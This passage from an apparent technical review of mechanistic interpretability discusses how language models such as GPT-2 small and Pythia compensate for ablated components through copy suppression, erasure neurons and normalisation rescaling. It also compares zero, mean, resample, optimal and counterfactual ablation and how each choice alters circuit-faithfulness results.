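In both cases, ablating A gives the same loss and raises B's contribution by 1.4. A researcher who records only these changes can't tell whether B took over or stopped interfering. The researcher could distinguish the two by measuring B's contribution in the intact model or by ablating B.

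The two cases also differ in whether the small loss is misleading. With a backup, A supplied all of the 2.0 in the intact model, so a loss of 0.6 understates its contribution. With suppression, the intact model gained only 0.6 from having A, because B removed the rest. The ablation measures this net gain correctly, while the direct effect overstates it.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The best-understood suppressor is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the heads that lower the right name's logit on the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and found that it mostly performs what they call copy suppression. When earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote a second "love", and the head makes "war" more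 likely by lowering the logit of "love".

The head's weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output after attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head gave the predicted token the highest attention score in the vocabulary.

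These calculations consider one token at a time, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the description on real text. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions, measured against a baseline in which the head's direct effect was mean-ablated.

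Copy suppression produces self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. On the IOI task, the name movers promote "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by lowering Mary's logit. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress. To find out how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured each later head's direct effect on the logit difference before and after. They defined a head's share of the repair as

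share = (its effect after − its effect before) / (sum of the same change over all later heads)

Head 10.7 and the similar head 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. When the name movers stop copying the name, the backup heads attend to it more and the suppressing heads attend to it less. Both changes help the right answer, but only the backup heads replace the lost copying.

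McDougall and colleagues can't fully explain even the suppressing heads' response. On the IOI task, the part of the name movers' output that promotes the predicted name accounted for only some of the change in that response. It should have accounted for all of the change if the suppressing heads responded only to the predicted name.

A suppressing head can have a backup of its own. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the copied word remains strongly predicted, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss to its effect on head 11.10. The same head can therefore compensate for one ablation by suppressing less and for another by suppressing more.

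Head 10.7 works against the right answer on IOI sentences, but it improves the model's predictions on average on ordinary text. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form because a very confident prediction lowers the loss only slightly when it is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong. They may also form to restrain simple copying by earlier heads.

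Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which could make it tend to repeat the current token. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices and were trained without dropout, so neither a shared matrix nor dropout is necessary for it. They have not tested the remaining explanations, but each offers a reason, unrelated to surviving damage, why a model might contain opposing components.

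### Erasure by neurons

In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit, but lowered it less when an attention layer was removed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these MLP layers may be managing the contents of the residual stream. If so, some of their neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because they respond to the model's developing prediction.

To find the neurons responsible for self-repair, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, they picked the neuron whose direct effect had risen most. Before the ablation, this neuron had typically lowered the correct token's logit, and afterwards it lowered it less, as expected from anti-erasure. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so an average over the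 layer would have hidden the neuron's suppression.

They then ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how much of its direct effect individual neurons in the final MLP layer restored. In Llama-7B, they ablated head 30.8 and looked at the 2% of tokens where it mattered most. In over 40% of these cases, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

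Choosing the best neuron separately for each token favours large values, because one of the 11,008 will always have changed the most. The most helpful neurons also varied from text to text. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the selected tokens. So there does not seem to be a fixed group of erasure neurons that a researcher could find once and hold constant.

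The most helpful neurons are also only part of the layer's response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of its neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% changed in both directions, so their changes partly cancelled out. The gains of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair.

Not all of the neurons that contributed to self-repair were suppressors. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron had a negative direct effect on average. Others increased a contribution that was not negative to begin with, which is closer to what a backup does. Anti-erasure is well supported as one source of repair in MLP layers, but the Llama-7B result is evidence that it is not the only one.

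### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some self-repair requires no change in any component's output. Before the model computes its logits, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually reduces this length, so the normalisation divides what remains by a smaller number, which enlarges it.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. Let r be the final stream and u the vector that reads off the right token's logit, with the normalisation's fixed weights included. The original logit is

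logit = (r · u) / S

The ablation changes the head's output by h and the scaling factor to S′, so the new logit is

new logit = (r · u + h · u) / S′ = (S/S′) × logit + (S/S′) × (h · u)/S

The term (h · u)/S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scaling factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

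Suppose the logit is 15, the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then

0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

Without rescaling, the logit would have fallen by 0.5. The self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the direct effect, although the scaling factor changed by only 2% and the outputs of all other components were unchanged. The self-repair is this large because rescaling acts on the whole logit of 15, while the head had contributed only a small part of it.

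Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream because components often write in similar directions. Removing an output that points partly the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, and a replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation on head 11.2 in Pythia-160M and found that S/S′ was above 1 on 90.7% of the tokens where the head had its highest direct effects. With zero ablation, the figure was 100%.

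Rescaling has less effect on the model's prediction than on a single logit. Multiplying every logit by 1.02 can't change which token ranks first, and it widens the gap between two tokens by only 2%, or about 0.07 at the usual IOI logit difference of 3.56. Measuring one token's logit will therefore show more of this kind of repair than measuring a logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling by normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers and models. They subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair, attributed the remainder to normalisation, and divided it by the head's direct effect. They again used high-effect tokens and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100.

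The figure is calculated as a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of self-repair. Because of the limits, rescaling could produce an average of 30% by restoring about 30% of the effect on most tokens, or by restoring all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. Setting negative values to zero also raises the average. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise estimate.

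### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues treat later components' standing opposition to an earlier signal as the single principle behind self-repair.

Their evidence comes from the true-or-false experiment in which they controlled the dose λ. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured the margin between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words. They call the one or two neurons that carry more than half of this margin the core.

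They held the core at doses from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement) and beyond, and tested later parts of the model, which they call directions. A direction is a neuron or a similarly small part of an attention head or MLP layer. They overwrote its value with the one it had on the opposite statement, with the core dosed correspondingly there, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the direction's contribution E. If E is positive, the direction supports the right answer, and if E is negative, it works against it. For doses between −1 and 1, the results approximately follow a straight line:

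E = own + γλ

"Own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to that signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less without it. The table applies the fitted values to three neurons.

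| Neuron | Own | γ | E at λ = 1 | E at λ = 0 | E at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27 (counterweight) | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral, layer 24 (counterweight) | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Qwen, layer 25 (relay) | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.113 | 0.068 | 0.023 |

The first neuron fits the idea of withdrawn opposition. When the core's signal disappears, the neuron's contribution rises by 1.162, which would be measured as self-repair, but the contribution still counts against the right answer.

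The Mistral neuron is also a counterweight by this definition, but most researchers would call it a backup, because it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right answer once the signal is gone. A negative γ therefore shows that a direction responds against the core's signal, but not that it was lowering the right answer's score in the intact model.

### How well the line fits

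Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone, before varying any dose, to select directions that strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of the 68 that reliably responded to the core, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 that the core could influence, seven showed no detectable response and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The proportion of counterweights applies only to directions selected in this way. It also differed between models, from 18 counterweights and no relays in Llama to 11 counterweights and 8 relays in Mistral.

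At the two doses left out of the fit, the lines explained from 65% of the variation in Mistral to 91% in Llama, so a sudden switch at one dose is unlikely. This doesn't show that the response is a straight line, because the two doses lay between the fitted ones and a slightly curved line predicted them better. Past a dose of −1, most responses leveled off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines.

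A direction could also switch on abruptly at a different dose for each pair of statements, and the average response over several hundred pairs would still rise gradually. Testing this would require measuring individual pairs at enough doses to see the shape of each response.

The weights provide separate evidence that the responses are a property of the model and not just of the experiment. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely what the core writes matches what the direction reads, relative to 2,000 randomly chosen readers in the same layer. Directions with a closer match tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict whether γ is positive or negative. It also correlates with a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as with γ, so it may reflect general importance for the task.

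Rescaling explains little of these results. For one prominent counterweight in each of three models, it could account for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. Rescaling also multiplies a contribution by a positive factor, so it can't turn opposition into support. The 4.5% limit is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with a different one, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, whereas deleting the signal usually does. They say their limit does not apply to deletions.

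### The same test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small to see whether the law holds elsewhere. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to create the opposite prompt. Ten heads of the circuit are in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

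Head 10.7 had the strongest response, with a γ of −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next strongest, the backup head 11.2. The seven also included the name mover 10.0, so even a main contributor can be a counterweight. The size of γ correlated with how strongly the core's output feeds into a head's queries, but not with how strongly it feeds into the head's keys or values. This agrees with earlier evidence that the name movers influence where later heads attend.

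The contribution of head 11.10, the other suppressing head, fell and then rose as the core's signal weakened, so it did not fit a straight line. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, head 11.10's response became nearly straight and its γ went from −0.070 to −0.270. Head 10.7 had been transmitting much of the core's influence on head 11.10 while also changing in response to the core.

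The two remaining heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response. Both are backups in the original circuit, and head 10.6's direct effect tripled in the earlier deletion experiment. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the core still copies a name after the names are exchanged, though a different one. A head that responds to whether any name has been copied would react to a deletion but not to an exchange. However, the two experiments also used different measures and removed different sets of name movers. The result for these two heads is uncertain, because all ten heads had a reliable γ when Ahmad and colleagues measured contributions the way they had on the factual task.

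### One mechanism or several

A model's weights are fixed, so all self-repair in some sense exists before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues make the stronger claim that components already respond to small changes in the signal, so a deletion reveals an existing dependence rather than activating a dormant component. The fitted lines support this, as does the finding that the IOI backups grew gradually when researchers weakened the name movers in steps.

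Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 both have a negative γ, but removing the name movers makes 10.7 suppress Mary's name less and makes 11.2 copy it more. The law describes both responses with one formula but doesn't show that they have the same cause. Rescaling does not fit the law, because it can restore part of a logit while every component's output stays the same.

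Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the law would not describe a direction that does not respond to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation, and that their results do not rule out such directions. The co-ablation experiments show that backup heads do support the right answer after the name movers are removed.

It is also unclear how much of the total repair the counterweights provide. Ahmad and colleagues set the core to its value from the opposite statement, then overwrote the most prominent counterweight in the same way. This removed 31% of the remaining margin on true statements in Gemma and 1.7% in Llama. In Qwen it increased the margin, because the counterweight was still working against the right answer. The researchers fitted each direction separately and did not show that the directions together account for all the compensation.

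Apart from the IOI test, the evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, measured at one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law applies when a model writes longer passages. Existing opposition probably explains much of the self-repair they observed, but self-repair in general is still better explained by several mechanisms.

### What the intact model uses

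The difference between these explanations matters for claims about what information the model uses. A backup that took over after the ablation may have contributed little to the original answer, so its response mainly shows what the model could have used instead. If a suppressor stopped suppressing, it was already part of the original computation. Its response reveals no spare capacity, and the model may have no other way to produce the answer.

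The ablated component's role differs too. In the example with x = 2, the output depended on A for only 0.6 of the logit, because the other 1.4 was already cancelled in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues make the related point that a layer's direct effect alone does not describe what the layer does for the output if later MLP layers reliably undo part of what it writes.

The information A carries may matter more than this net effect suggests. B has to detect A's signal to suppress it, so the model uses the signal both to raise the logit and to determine how much to lower it. If the two effects cancelled exactly, as in the toy erasure system of McGrath and colleagues, a researcher could correctly conclude that the logit does not depend on A, but would be wrong to conclude that no later component uses A's information.

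Self-repair through rescaling gives no evidence about any other component's role. Removing a head can look harmless because the rest of the stream became larger, rather than because the model had another source for what the head supplied. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor at its original value during an ablation, which removes the effect of rescaling while still allowing later heads and neurons to respond.

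## What zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation each remove

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with another value, which can itself affect the model's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common choices of value in one notation. Let A(x) be the component's normal output on an input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when a researcher sets the component's output to a. The model's normal output is then M(x, A(x)).

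| Ablation | Value of a | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | average of A(x′) over a reference set | What happens if its output stays at the average and stops varying? |
| Resample | A(x′) for one random input x′ | What happens if it responds to a different input? |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest average loss | How well can the model do if its output is constant? |

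All four methods replace A(x) with a value that carries no information about x, as long as the researcher draws x′ independently of x for resample ablation and averages over enough inputs for mean ablation. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding random noise to A(x) is only a partial ablation, because some of the original value remains.

Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because it takes the replacement from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, so the replacement may still carry useful information about x. The words of the two inputs also have to line up. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't line up, because "not" shifts the words after it.

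### The constant that zero ablation deletes

A component's output is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average:

A(x) = average + (A(x) − average)

A component's activation on a given input is the sum of its average across inputs and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the average but replaces the deviation with the one from another input.

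Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value because later components may rely on the average as an implicit bias, a fixed amount they always receive. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the IOI task and used means instead. The nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment are a clear example of this reliance, since setting them to zero did damage but replacing their values with those from other questions did not.

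If a component's average is close to zero, zero and mean ablation give similar results. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama examined attention neurons, the numbers that a head computes before applying its final matrix. Most neurons had values centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two separate peaks. The average of a neuron with two peaks may be a value that it rarely takes, so they proposed "peak ablation", which sets the neuron to its most common value.

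They then ablated a random half of the attention neurons in four models. In Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. With values from random or generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. None of these replacements depends on the current input, so they all remove the same information. The differences in accuracy must come from what the replacements add.

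The ranking varied between models. In an image model, zero, mean and peak ablation were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero ablation preserved more accuracy than peak ablation once 90% of the neurons were ablated. Resampling's poor results also depend on the unusual texts that supplied the replacement values, and it would probably do better with values from ordinary text.

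### How the reference set defines removal

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name is repeated, and a head that supplies this signal could look unimportant. To remove the signal, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

They wanted to keep grammatical information, so they calculated a separate mean for each template. The same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, and averaging over all the templates would have mixed the two.

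Using a different kind of sentence as the reference can add false information as well as remove a signal. On sentences with three unrelated names, a head that detects repetition produces its usual output for no repetition. Writing the mean of those outputs into an IOI sentence may therefore give later heads a false signal that no name is repeated.

The reference set can also be too small. IOI sentences vary in length, so few of them reach the last positions. If only one sentence reaches a position, the average there is that sentence's own value, and mean ablation removes nothing there. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

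In resample ablation, the set of possible donor inputs matters in the same way. Li and Janson found that resampling did a lot of damage on IOI, where sentences come from several templates and a donor may have different words at nearly every position. It did less damage on the task of completing a span of years, which has a single template, so a donor differs only in its subject and years.

### One unit on the dose scale

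Suppose again that a unit has the value 3 on the true version of a sentence and 1 on the false version. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, a dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the versions, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its value from the opposite version.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true version | Dose on the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
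| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from the false version | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Resample from the true version | 3 | 1 | −1 |

On the true version, zero ablation overshoots the unit's normal signal for a false statement, because it lowers the reading to 0 instead of 1. On the false version, it doubles the correct signal, which might even improve the answer. The size of the overshoot depends on the unit's average reading. If the readings were 103 and 101, they would still differ by the same amount, but zero ablation would give doses of −102 on the true version and 102 on the false version.

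The mean is neutral here because the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. If three quarters of them were true, the mean would be 2.5 and the dose on the true version would be 0.5, leaving half the original signal.

Even a balanced mean is not neutral for every pair. Suppose the unit reads 2.7 and 2.3 on another pair of sentences, and the dataset mean is still 2. The mean is then below both readings, so it is a dose of −2.5 on the true version, another overshoot. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation could give doses as large as 5.1 in either direction in their data.

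When the original statement is true, resampling from its false version inserts the opposite signal at full strength, while resampling from another true statement may change almost nothing. With equal numbers of each, the inserted signal averages about zero, as in mean ablation, but in a typical run it is close to one extreme or the other. If the signal were always 1 or −1, with equal probability, its variance would be 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

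Giving a component the value it would have on another input can increase the loss much more than removing its information. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that relies entirely on one component and always assigns its answer a probability of 1. If the component's information were removed and the model assigned each label a probability of one half, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead took its value from the other input, the model would assign the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss would be infinite.

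### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

The best-known argument for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022. Causal scrubbing is a method for testing an explanation of how a network produces some behaviour. The researcher first specifies which parts of the network compute which intermediate results, and which parts do not matter. The method then makes the replacements that the explanation implies should be harmless:

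- A part that supposedly computes an intermediate result receives its value from another input with the same result.
- A part that supposedly does not matter receives its value from any input.

For example, suppose the explanation is that part A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and that part C is irrelevant. Since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, swapping A's values between an input that starts with 5 and one that starts with 8 should not hurt performance. C's value can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making such replacements at every step. It then compares the network's average performance with its original performance, and a large difference counts against the explanation.

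Redwood Research distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a component does not matter. The stronger is that the network never uses the component's output, and the right test for that would be to replace the output with enormous numbers. This would break almost any model, so researchers usually mean only that the output carries no task-relevant information about the current input. The network may still need the output to stay within its usual range.

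Resampling tests this weaker claim directly, because it keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only the connection between those values and the current input. Zero and mean ablation may use a value that the component never produces. If a unit is always either 1 or −1, its mean could be 0. Redwood Research objects that such values can have unpredictable effects on performance, and that a constant removes variation the model may depend on.

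Li and Janson argue that resampling can put the model in an unfamiliar state even though it inserts values the model normally produces. A neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination the model has never encountered. Resampling is therefore a demanding test of whether a component is irrelevant, but a poor measure of how important it is. If performance survives many random replacements, the output probably does not depend on the component's information. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the wrong information that the replacements inserted.

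### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, though they regard causal scrubbing as the better standard. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections and the circuits were easier to read. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

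For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a target level, usually 0.15. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They froze every node (such as a neuron or an attention channel) outside the circuit at its mean activation over the pretraining data.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the excluded nodes at their means is a strictly weaker test than letting them take any value from the pretraining data. In early experiments, they found it much harder to preserve performance under the stronger test. Causal scrubbing also involves swapping values that supposedly mean the same thing, and their circuits passed that test on only some tasks.

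They argue that the weaker test still gives meaningful results. An unusual mean affects the result only if the circuit depends on the frozen node, and then it should hurt performance much more often than help it. So mean ablation would tend to make their circuits look worse than they are. It could still hide a dependence on variation in the excluded nodes. To reduce this risk, they ablated the circuits' own nodes and confirmed that performance collapsed. The collapse shows that the circuits are necessary, but an incomplete circuit can pass the same check.

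They also preferred mean ablation to swapping values between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs but is the same within each pair, so a swap leaves the name intact, and a search based on swaps misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation substitutes the mean over pretraining data, which does not preserve the name, so the search has to include that part.

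Paired swaps gave better scores in early experiments but less satisfying circuits. That was a good reason for Gao and colleagues to choose means over paired swaps, but not over full resampling. They say that full confidence in the circuits will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson begin with a question about importance: what is the best performance that the model could have achieved on a task without the component? They impose four requirements on an ablation that answers it:

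1. It measures performance by how closely the ablated model's predictions match the original model's.
2. It changes only the chosen component's value and lets the rest of the model compute as usual.
3. The replacement carries no information about the input.
4. Among such replacements, it uses the one that does the least damage.

Ablation can do harm in two ways, and the fourth requirement follows from the difference between them. Deletion removes information that later components needed. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with what the other components convey. If neither of two replacements carries information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from deletion.

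The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where L is the loss. Li and Janson use the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

No other total ablation can do less damage on average. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its average loss is an average over the losses of many constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. The damage from any total ablation therefore splits into two parts:

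damage = damage with a* + extra damage from spoofing

Suppose the unit from the earlier example takes the values 3 and 1 equally often, and the model outputs the square of this value, 9 or 1. The table gives the average squared error for each ablation.

| Ablation | Output after ablation | Average squared error | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 | 25 |
| Resample | 9 or 1, at random | 32 | 16 |
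| Mean (2) | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Optimal (about 2.24) | 5 | 16 | 0 |

All four ablations remove the same information, and without it the error is at least 16. The mean is slightly worse than the optimal constant because the square of the average reading differs from the average of the squares. Li and Janson note that the mean would be optimal for squared error if the output depended linearly on the component.

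There is no formula for a* in a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the search stops short of the best constant, the result overstates the minimum damage.

### The comparison on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the IOI task. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each sentence with random, distinct ones. They consider this the best earlier way to measure the effect of deleting information, because the altered sentence is unlikely to introduce conflicting information, and they used it as a standard of comparison.

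| Ablation | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal damage as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Using a better constant as the replacement for a typical component eliminated two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Li and Janson conclude that earlier methods mostly measured spoofing.

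Of the total ablations, optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to counterfactual ablation's. The median damage across components was similar for the two methods, but the mean was more than eight times as large for counterfactual ablation, so the methods must differ greatly for a minority of components. Counterfactual ablation can't have removed more information than optimal ablation, so its additional damage presumably came from the names it inserted.

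### Whether the best constant can hide use

Because optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, it may lead a researcher to underestimate how much the model normally relies on a component. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, especially if the model can reach the same answer in several ways. But they argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because such redundancy would waste its capacity.

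This reply is weak for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other heads compensate for most of the contribution lost when the name movers are ablated. Optimal ablation still lets those heads compensate. The search for a* may even favour a constant that increases compensation, since compensation lowers the loss, although Li and Janson did not test for this.

The same problem arises in interpreting circuits. When Li and Janson fixed everything outside a circuit at optimal constants, they found IOI circuits with 1,000 connections whose predictions diverged 62% less from the full model's than those of circuits found with mean ablation. They take this to show that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought. The constants might instead have helped the circuits perform computations they do not normally perform.

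The constant can also contain information about the task, though not about the individual input. If the right answer to nine out of ten questions is "Yes", a constant that promotes "Yes" will lower the loss and make the component look less important. Li and Janson limit this risk in circuits by training one constant for each component. They considered training one for each connection but thought this might increase the model's computational capacity.

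Optimal ablation can also err in the other direction. A component that always conveys exact information may have no neutral value, so even the best constant would give later components false information. Li and Janson therefore say that their method reduces spoofing but does not eliminate it.

Optimal ablation gives the lowest average loss of any total ablation, so a large effect under it implies a large effect under zero, mean and resample ablation too. A large effect under optimal ablation is therefore the strongest evidence of the four that the output depends on a component. Low damage under resampling is better evidence that the output does not depend on the component's information, because it implies low damage under optimal ablation, while the reverse does not hold. Low damage under either method could mean that the component is unused or that it has a duplicate or a backup.

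## When the choice of ablation changes the conclusion

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove and insert different things, so two researchers can test the same circuit and disagree about whether it explains the model's behaviour. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, the token positions they ablated, and whether they replaced a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections. Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits to see how much these choices matter.

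### The IOI circuit

With every head outside their circuit mean-ablated, Wang and colleagues calculated its score of 87% as

score = 100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

A score above 100% means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name. The table shows the scores Miller and colleagues got when they changed one part of the test at a time.

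| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower (statistically significant for heads, but not for connections) |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher than for the opposite order |
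| Average the percentages of individual sentences | Much higher |

The difference between heads and connections matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. An intact head keeps its connections to all the other intact heads, including connections that the description leaves out, so they tested a larger circuit than the one they described. When Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside the described connections, at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This counts against the description, because the isolated circuit no longer behaves like the model. The description may omit connections that normally lower the right name's score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to new languages, raises the similar possibility that a set of heads scores well when all the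 others are zeroed partly because some of the others had been interfering.

The size of the reference set also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template. A mean over so few is noisy and may push the model towards particular wrong names, whereas a mean over many mostly removes information. A circuit may therefore score low because the reference set is small, not because the circuit is poor.

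The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. The averages are equal, so their ratio is 100%. But the individual scores are 300% and 60%, which average 180%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which hides such variation. Their circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the individual scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and that a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

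### Two more circuits

The second circuit comes from a small attention-only model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. The researchers who found the circuit tested it by resampling heads. Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, and the circuit scored much better when they used means than when they used resampled values. They note that choosing another of these tests might have led the original researchers to trust the circuit more or less.

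The largest change came in a circuit for sports facts in Pythia-2.8B. The model completes prompts such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", choosing between football, basketball and baseball, and an answer counts as correct if the right sport scores higher than the other two. When everything was ablated, accuracy was about 33% under mean ablation, as expected from guessing, and 0% under resampling. Accuracy was also 0% when the circuit was kept and everything else was resampled, although the circuit had done far better under mean ablation.

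Losing information can't by itself push accuracy below chance. The replacement values came from prompts about a player of a different sport, so they inserted evidence for a wrong answer. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit can identify the sport when the rest of the model supplies little information about the player, while resampling tests whether it can do so when the rest of the model promotes another sport, which is much harder. The circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component involved, so the score of zero doesn't refute them. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement.

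### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine which circuit is best, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled directly from a written program, so researchers know exactly what every part does. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier tokens that are the letter x. One attention head receives position information through a direct connection from the input. This information is the same for every input, so resampling leaves it intact and the connection appears unnecessary, but zero ablation deletes it and the program fails.

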